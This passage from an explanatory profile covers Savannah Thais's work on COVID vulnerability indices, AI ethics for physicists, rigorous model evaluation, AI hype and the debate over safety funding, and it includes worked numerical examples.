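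In 2022, Thais presented a second study, *Understanding Historical, Socio-Economic, and Policy Contributions to COVID-19 Health Inequities*, with Shaine Leibowitz, Allie Saizan and Ashay Singh. dblp's *19th ISCRAM 2022* (2022) lists it among the papers from a conference on crisis information systems in Tarbes, France. Thais later explained that the team grouped communities with similar values on the index's variables, assembled data on them over time and compared their outcomes to learn how communities build resilience. Comparing similar communities is a better guide to causes than ranking predictors across all communities, because it removes some of the other differences between them, though not those that nobody recorded.

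In her seminar slides, Thais draws on both studies to suggest policies. She calls better preparation for college and investment in community colleges "key to crisis resilience", and suggests that equal pay and more control over shifts for part-time workers could strengthen local economies. The 2021 study gives these ideas little support, because the algorithm selected neither education nor part-time work from the original variables for economic harm. Support for them must come from the comparison of similar communities, but a county that invests in its colleges may also have a stronger tax base or more stable employers. Thais also suggests that mobile clinics combined with community organisations could improve health in rural and poor areas. The 2021 study did not test this, because its outcome was hospital numbers, not health.

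A stronger test would track counties before and after a policy change and compare them with similar counties without the change. On JOGL, the team proposed plotting vulnerability scores over time and looking for shifts around events such as new policies. The plan had no comparison group, so something else happening at the time could have caused any shift. The policy suggestions are reasonable hypotheses, but the two studies do not establish that they would work.

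### The argument of the 2020 essay

Thais published *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now* on 9 July 2020, while the team was building the index. The essay first sets aside artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any cognitive task that a human can. Thais considered this "a long way off" and in many ways not much closer than in 1951, a judgement that later progress has made look too cautious. She argued that preoccupation with such a machine distracts from the harm that AI already does. Governments and companies were using poorly tested, uninterpretable algorithms in decisions about bail, jobs and health care, and the rare audits often found bias or inaccuracy. Her argument about these harms holds however far off general intelligence was. She acknowledged that discussion of ethics at AI conferences had grown since she began attending in 2016, and that NeurIPS was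 about to require a statement of social impact with every submission.

She then described physicists' own part in AI. About half of the courses and tutorials planned before the American Physical Society's March Meeting that year were about AI. Many physicists also leave for technology companies, and others do research that advances both physics and AI. She argued that physicists have relevant skills because their work often requires careful analysis of algorithmic bias and of how a model reaches its results. She concluded that they have a duty to take part, and that they are responsible for the consequences of their algorithms even if they built them for physics.

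The essay gives two grounds for that duty, and they do not apply equally to all physicists. The first, responsibility for consequences, applies most to those who develop new methods or take them into industry. Someone who fits an existing network to detector data contributes very little to an algorithm used in bail decisions. The second, having useful skills, applies to more physicists, but only if those skills are useful outside physics.

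### From detector bias to social bias

Physicists routinely deal with bias in classifiers. In Gwangju, Thais presented a method that penalizes a classifier for relying on a nuisance variable. In principle, the same penalty could discourage a bail algorithm from relying on race.

The labels are a problem, however. In a particle simulation, the program records which objects are electrons. Data on reoffending usually records arrests rather than offences, and if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the algorithm learns from biased labels. Researchers need to know about policing to find this bias, because training the algorithm better won't reveal it.

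Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide what counts as fair. Suppose an algorithm is applied to two groups of 100 people, and in each group it flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend. The algorithm flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. In the second group, 20 people will reoffend. It flags 16 of them and 16 others, so only half of its flags are correct. The error rates are the same in both groups, but a flag is less reliable in the second. A physicist will recognise this as the effect of a larger background on purity and would set the threshold that gives the best measurement, but a court has to make a moral and legal choice between equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

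In her 2022 slides, Thais notes that physics, unlike many fields that use machine learning, has an approximately reliable mathematical model behind its data, and that physicists often know the true confounding variables. They can therefore check whether a technique for removing bias works, which makes physics a good place to develop such techniques. However, the techniques may not work on data about people, where the confounders are often unknown.

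Others in the field have also treated working with data about people as needing extra preparation. A network that trains doctoral students at the LHC and in industry had an ethics adviser, and *SMARTHEP (2026)* reports that the training focused on biases that arise when students apply particle-physics methods to such data, for example in fraud detection. *How Community Agreements Can Improve Workplace Culture in Physics (2022)* notes that physicists rarely examine their own preconceptions because what they study has no emotions, needs or rights.

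Thais accepts much of this. She told Columbia University's Data Science Institute that she pushes for work with social scientists, legal scholars and the communities where AI is used. The skills that carry over best from physics are testing habits, such as uncertainty quantification and blinding, in which analysts settle their method before they see the result. Researchers can use these to show that a system is unreliable, but not to decide what it should do.

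### Bringing the case to physicists

Thais began making this case before the essay appeared. She was due to chair a session called "AI and Humanity: Governance, Design, and Ethics" at the March Meeting in Denver on 2 March 2020, but the society cancelled the meeting at the last moment because of the coronavirus. The programme included her talk *Physicists' Involvement in AI and AI Ethics* (2020). In the abstract, Thais argued that physicists had to consider the effects on society because physics was by then shaping new algorithms as well as using them. She organised another session on AI governance and ethics in 2021.

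Thais also joined an effort to bring the subject into Snowmass, the process in which American particle physicists plan their field's future. A letter of interest proposed work on the ethics of computational research and the role of scientists. By December 2022 she was writing a white paper on ethics in computing with the physicists Brian Nord, of Fermilab, and Aishik Ghosh, with input from researchers in AI ethics.

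That month, by then at Columbia, she gave her seminar on ethical data science for physicists. Thais divided AI ethics into six areas:

- **Data collection and storage:** her examples include a crisis helpline that shared users' conversations with a for-profit spin-off.
- **Task design and learning incentives:** a news feed designed to keep people on a platform can spread misinformation.
- **Model bias and fairness:** a model may treat some groups worse than others.
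- **Model robustness:** a model may fail when conditions change.
- **Equity in deployment and outcomes:** companies and landlords may install facial recognition in poor neighbourhoods, where residents have no say in it.
- **Downstream and diffuse impacts:** using traffic data to improve the flow of cars may weaken the case for investing in public transport.

Only the third and fourth areas are mainly about the model itself, so a physicist who checks only its performance will miss most of the list.

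She also gave physicists questions to ask about their own projects. For particle physics, she asked whether the work is reproducible, whether it could reveal anything about how machine learning works, and where else people might use the technology. For industry work and side projects, she asked where the data comes from, whether a less invasive method exists, and whether the problem needs a technological solution at all. Other questions concern where bias could enter, what guarantees the developer can give, and who will benefit or be harmed. Finally, she asked physicists whether the answers fit their personal code of ethics. Relying on each physicist's own code makes the questions easy to adopt, but two physicists could give the same answers and reach opposite decisions.

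Her own index does well on some of these questions. It uses public county-level data and identifies no individuals. Bias could still enter through the case counts, which miss infections where tests are scarce, and a county average can hide a poor neighbourhood in a prosperous county. On its JOGL page, the team warned that an inaccurate model could be worse than none. It also reported that non-profits found the tool useful in early testing and that there was interest in a custom score for Planned Parenthood on access to sexual-health education. These reports are evidence of demand for the index, but they do not show that it helped aid reach the right places.

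## Columbia and Hunter College: AI as a subject of measurement (2022 to 2026)

Thais joined Columbia in 2022, where her research increasingly focused on measuring AI models themselves. Columbia University's Data Science Institute introduced her as a Research Scientist, while the Alan Turing Institute listed her as an Associate Research Scientist on its speaker page from April 2024. She was also an Adjunct Professor, according to her Hunter College profile. The Data Science Institute does not tie its research scientists to one department. In Verma's interview *A More Scientific Approach to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024), Thais said she had worked with people from public health and from Columbia's schools of law, social work, and international and public affairs.

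She joined Hunter College in autumn 2025, according to its computer science department's web page. The listing for her December 2025 talk *Good AI for Physics Needs AI Ethics* gives Hunter as her institution. *Designing Responsible AI*, her abstract for a March 2026 American Physical Society meeting, still lists Columbia, her former institution.

### Model building as an experiment

Thais argues that researchers should build a model the way physicists run an experiment. She told Verma that she often sees "a hodgepodge approach where the only goal is model accuracy". When such a model fails, its developers may not know which step went wrong. She set out an alternative in *AI Ethics + Fundamental Physics*, a talk at the 2024 EuCAIFCon conference, using the identification of Higgs bosons at ATLAS as her example.

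The researcher starts with that goal and a hypothesis, for example, that the angle between a particle's decay products helps to identify a Higgs boson. She then finds a labelled dataset that contains the angle, ideally one that others have used, and trains one model she chose beforehand. Next she compares the model with existing systems, taking uncertainty into account, and decides whether to use it and why. She waits until then to revise the hypothesis, perhaps by adding the momentum of the decay products, or to try another type of model.

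The physics of the example shows why a specific hypothesis is useful. If two decay products are much lighter than the particle that produced them, that particle's mass m depends on their momenta, p₁ and p₂, and the angle θ between them:

m² ≈ 2p₁p₂(1 − cos θ)

If two decay products move at right angles with 88 GeV each, they come from a particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, the Higgs boson's mass. If they have 64.5 GeV each at the same angle, the particle's mass is about 91 GeV, which matches the Z boson. A model that receives only the angle cannot distinguish the two cases, so if it performs poorly, the researcher has a specific reason to add momentum to the inputs.

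Choosing the model before testing makes it less likely that a researcher will mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a new model that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of looking significantly better on a test. If a researcher tries 20 such models on independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Few machine-learning researchers can consider only one model, because they have to adjust many settings, but they can get much the same protection by choosing a model on one set of data and testing it once on another.

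Uncertainty matters for a similar reason. If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 test events, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so another model that scores 91% may not be better.

More data will not correct a badly designed test, however. Thais's example is *More Human than Human*, a study of political bias in ChatGPT by Motoki and colleagues. They compared the chatbot's ordinary answers to political statements with the answers it gave while impersonating people from one side of politics, and asked each question 100 times. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts random variation to a tenth but does not remove an error present in every run. Drawing on a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Thais objected that the prompts pushed the chatbot to choose among fixed answers and that the results depended on the order of the questions. She concluded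 that the study lacked construct validity, meaning that its test did not measure what the researchers said it did. Forced choices may be poor evidence of the opinions ChatGPT expresses to ordinary users.

### The empirical gap

In a set of slides from 2024, *AI Ethics for Science + Science for AI Ethics*, Thais described AI as having a "measurement problem" and connected it to what she calls the "empirical gap". Some machine-learning researchers prove results, for example about the statistical limits of a method. Many recent studies instead observe finished models and report unexpected abilities, so people have built something they understand poorly at a fundamental level. She also used "empirical gap" in the title of a 2024 article in Nature Reviews Physics, *Physics and the empirical gap of trustworthy AI*.

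*Is AI Physical*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also describes AI research as being in an empirical phase. It adds that fields of physics often alternate between collecting regularities and deriving results from first principles. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, so a period of observation doesn't mean a field has gone wrong. The danger is mistaking an observed pattern for an explanation, or assuming it will hold under new conditions.

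Physics can help close the gap because physicists often know what a model ought to learn. Thais and Murnane used this advantage when they compared equivariant networks. Her slides give another example, in which Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a network with one part that computes the forces between objects, then searched for a short equation that reproduced this part's output, balancing accuracy against complexity. Replacing the part with the equation made the predictions more accurate. Thais notes that training does not always succeed and that choosing the right equation is difficult. If physicists already know the force law, they can check whether the method recovers it. A method that fails this check deserves little trust elsewhere, but passing it does not guarantee that the method can explain a model used in hiring.

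She also borrows the idea of phase space, in which each possible state of a system is a single point. For a model that extracts policy recommendations from documents, she suggests axes such as sentence length, topic and the use of modal verbs like "should". Evaluators can then look for regions where the model fails. A model that is 95% accurate on short sentences and 60% accurate on long ones would average 91.5% on a test set in which a tenth of the sentences are long. It would be much less accurate for an agency whose documents consist mainly of long sentences. Thais acknowledges that, outside physics, researchers may be unable to list all the axes that matter.

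In the interview with Verma, Thais said that physicists have "a very specific idea of truth" that does not necessarily carry over to subjects without the same kind of data or measurability. Her own vulnerability index had this difficulty, since there is no record of how vulnerable a county really is. She also wants researchers to ask people in their communities what they want technology to do.

### The paper on AI hype

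Her fullest argument about AI research is *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which she presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Thais defines AI hype as any description of an AI system, or claim about its performance or capabilities, that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support requires a well-designed and reproducible study, results that generalise beyond the original experiment, and precise language. For example, a researcher may report that a model scored well on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but should not describe that score as language understanding. Theoretical support requires a statistical or mathematical proof.

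Few forecasts could meet this definition, and a forecast that artificial general intelligence is far away would not meet it either.

Thais puts much of the responsibility on researchers and developers. They may test a model on data that does not represent the people it will affect, omit the uncertainty of its predictions, or treat experts in other fields only as suppliers of data. Some attempt tasks that no model could do, such as judging criminality from a face, because the data has no causal connection to the answer.

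Investors add to the problem by expecting quick returns, which rewards researchers who exaggerate how new their work is and play down doubts about its safety. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Journalists then repeat researchers' loose language, and fiction shapes what both groups imagine AI to be.

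Her clearest example of harm is a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A 2021 external audit found that the tool missed most cases and generated many false alerts, despite the company's claims about its performance. In her EuCAIFCon slides, Thais notes that one of the tool's inputs was antibiotic use. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can do well on past records by using prescriptions that reflect doctors' suspicions, yet give little useful warning.

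The sepsis tool is good evidence that hospitals used a system that did not perform as claimed. It is weaker evidence that a wider culture of hype was the cause, because poor purchasing rules could have produced the same result. Thais cites broader support from a survey by Wang and colleagues, which examined 387 publications and found widespread, serious flaws in systems that predict people's futures and base decisions on the predictions. Thais also argues that such flaws undermine other research. For instance, a study of how to make a predictive system fair has little value if the system does not work.

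She proposes several remedies:

- Public funders should support research on uncertainty, reliability and alternatives to ever-larger models, which complements what companies already do.
- Developers should prove that a system works before they deploy it, and should stop treating benchmark scores as the main measure of success.
- Independent auditors should test high-stakes systems without assuming that they work.
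- Regulators should require documentation, at least for public-sector systems, and use existing laws on fraud, product liability and consumer protection.
- Journalists and the public need better technical knowledge.

Of these, using existing law could take effect soonest because it does not require a new statute or a change in research culture.

### What later progress changes

The paper also includes judgements of what AI could do in 2024, which have held up much less well than its argument about evidence. Thais wrote that the flaws of large language models made them largely untrustworthy and "perhaps of limited practical utility". She pointed to tests of abstraction and planning on which the models did much worse than people, and to research showing that models could exploit accidental patterns in a benchmark. Her main example of this was BERT, a language model from 2018.

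Some mathematics tests introduced since then are much harder to pass by exploiting such patterns. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions were known to the mathematicians who proposed them. OpenAI reported solving six. Anthropic calls the set a "genuinely held-out test", meaning that models could not have learned the answers in training. Solving six is good evidence of mathematical reasoning, although Anthropic adds that much depends on how the solutions were reached.

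Such results do not weaken her argument about validity. A system that can prove a theorem may still miss sepsis, so a hospital has to test it on patients like its own. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, which is not possible for a prediction about whether a family will need help next year.

### The dispute over safety funding

Thais argues that claims about imminent general intelligence also distort research funding. She defines AI safety and alignment as preventing a generally intelligent system from threatening humanity's existence, and writes that this work has attracted massive funding while organisations that address the harms of current systems receive relatively little. She gives no figures for either.

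Researchers who defend alignment work commonly answer that they have to do it before a dangerous system exists, because a catastrophic failure might be impossible to correct. This argument holds if there is a reasonable chance that such a system will arrive before the research is finished, even if general intelligence is not imminent. Recent results in mathematics make that chance harder to dismiss.

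Another answer is that the two kinds of work overlap. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* announces a research division that uses statistical physics to study the inner workings of models. The group maintains that alignment will require a scientific understanding of learning, beyond persuasive explanations of how a particular model behaves. Thais asks for something similar from the whole field, and such methods could help audit today's welfare algorithms as well as future systems. But the overlap does not settle the question of funding, because people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits may need lawyers and caseworkers, and a grant for interpretability research will not pay for them.

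### Climate science, education and workplaces

Thais has applied her ideas about evaluation to climate science. *Ethics in climate AI* (Acquaviva, Barnes and colleagues, 2024), a short opinion article she co-wrote, points out that treating all data points equally can favour regions with more and better data, often in the north and west of the world. Suppose 900 weather stations are in a region where a model's average error is 1°C, and 100 are in a region where it is 3°C. The average over all stations is only 1.2°C, which hides the poor performance in the second region.

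Acquaviva and colleagues recommend that scientists document the intended and inappropriate uses of their data. They also want researchers to test how models respond to changed conditions, since climate change will produce conditions absent from historical records. If a model is too complex to interpret directly, researchers can alter its inputs in physically meaningful ways and study the response. This work is slow, and journals mostly reward higher accuracy on a chosen dataset, so Acquaviva and colleagues ask reviewers and employers to give more credit for documentation and robustness. The article does not test whether these practices lead to better models.

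Two surveys studied people rather than models. In *AI Awareness Survey of Educators*, Heady and Thais (2025) sought to learn whether people recognise AI in everyday processes and what questions and concerns they have about it. They focused on educators because AI in the classroom raises questions about information literacy and the purpose of education.

Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, surveyed people who work in AI about their employers. Thais was one of nine authors, who came from five organisations, mostly groups for people under-represented in the field. The survey ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and had 1,260 participants, 796 of whom completed it. Most answers were favourable, but women, people of other minority genders and disabled people reported worse experiences. Of the 92 participants with a disability or chronic condition,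 about 46% were uncomfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer, and about 41% were not confident that they could request accommodations without harming their careers.

Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited heavily through under-represented groups, and women made up about 61% of the sample compared with roughly 22% of the field, so the totals cannot represent AI workers as a whole. Comparisons between groups are somewhat more informative, although people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. One question has a validity problem of the kind that Thais describes elsewhere. It asked whether participants experienced microaggressions, or subtle acts of discrimination, "because I am part of an underrepresented group". Members of majority groups could hardly say yes, so the wording accounts for some of the difference. The evidence on disability is more convincing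 because it does not depend on that question.

### Current research and public roles

At Hunter, Thais designs benchmarks that draw on expert subject knowledge and works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. In her March 2026 abstract, she also mentions measuring "scientist-like" reasoning in AI. She wants such tests to examine hypotheses about how a model behaves, not just its surface performance. Her csauthors.net publication list, which runs to June 2025, includes no paper titles about benchmarks or interpretability.

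One of the interpretability problems in her 2024 slides is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, spaced 120° apart. When one concept is active, its direction has a value of 1 and the other two each have a value of −0.5, because cos 120° = −0.5. If the network sets negative values to zero, only the active concept remains. Each neuron still responds to more than one concept, so a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will misread them.

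Thais also holds two public roles. The American Physical Society's *Panel on Public Affairs* lists her as the representative of the Forum on Physics and Society from January 2025 to the end of 2027. According to the society, the panel drafts reports and statements on public policy, which the society's council must approve before release. Brooklyn Community Board 4's *Committee Assignment List 2025-2026* (2025) lists her as a member of the board, which serves Bushwick and advises the city on local matters such as land use and services.
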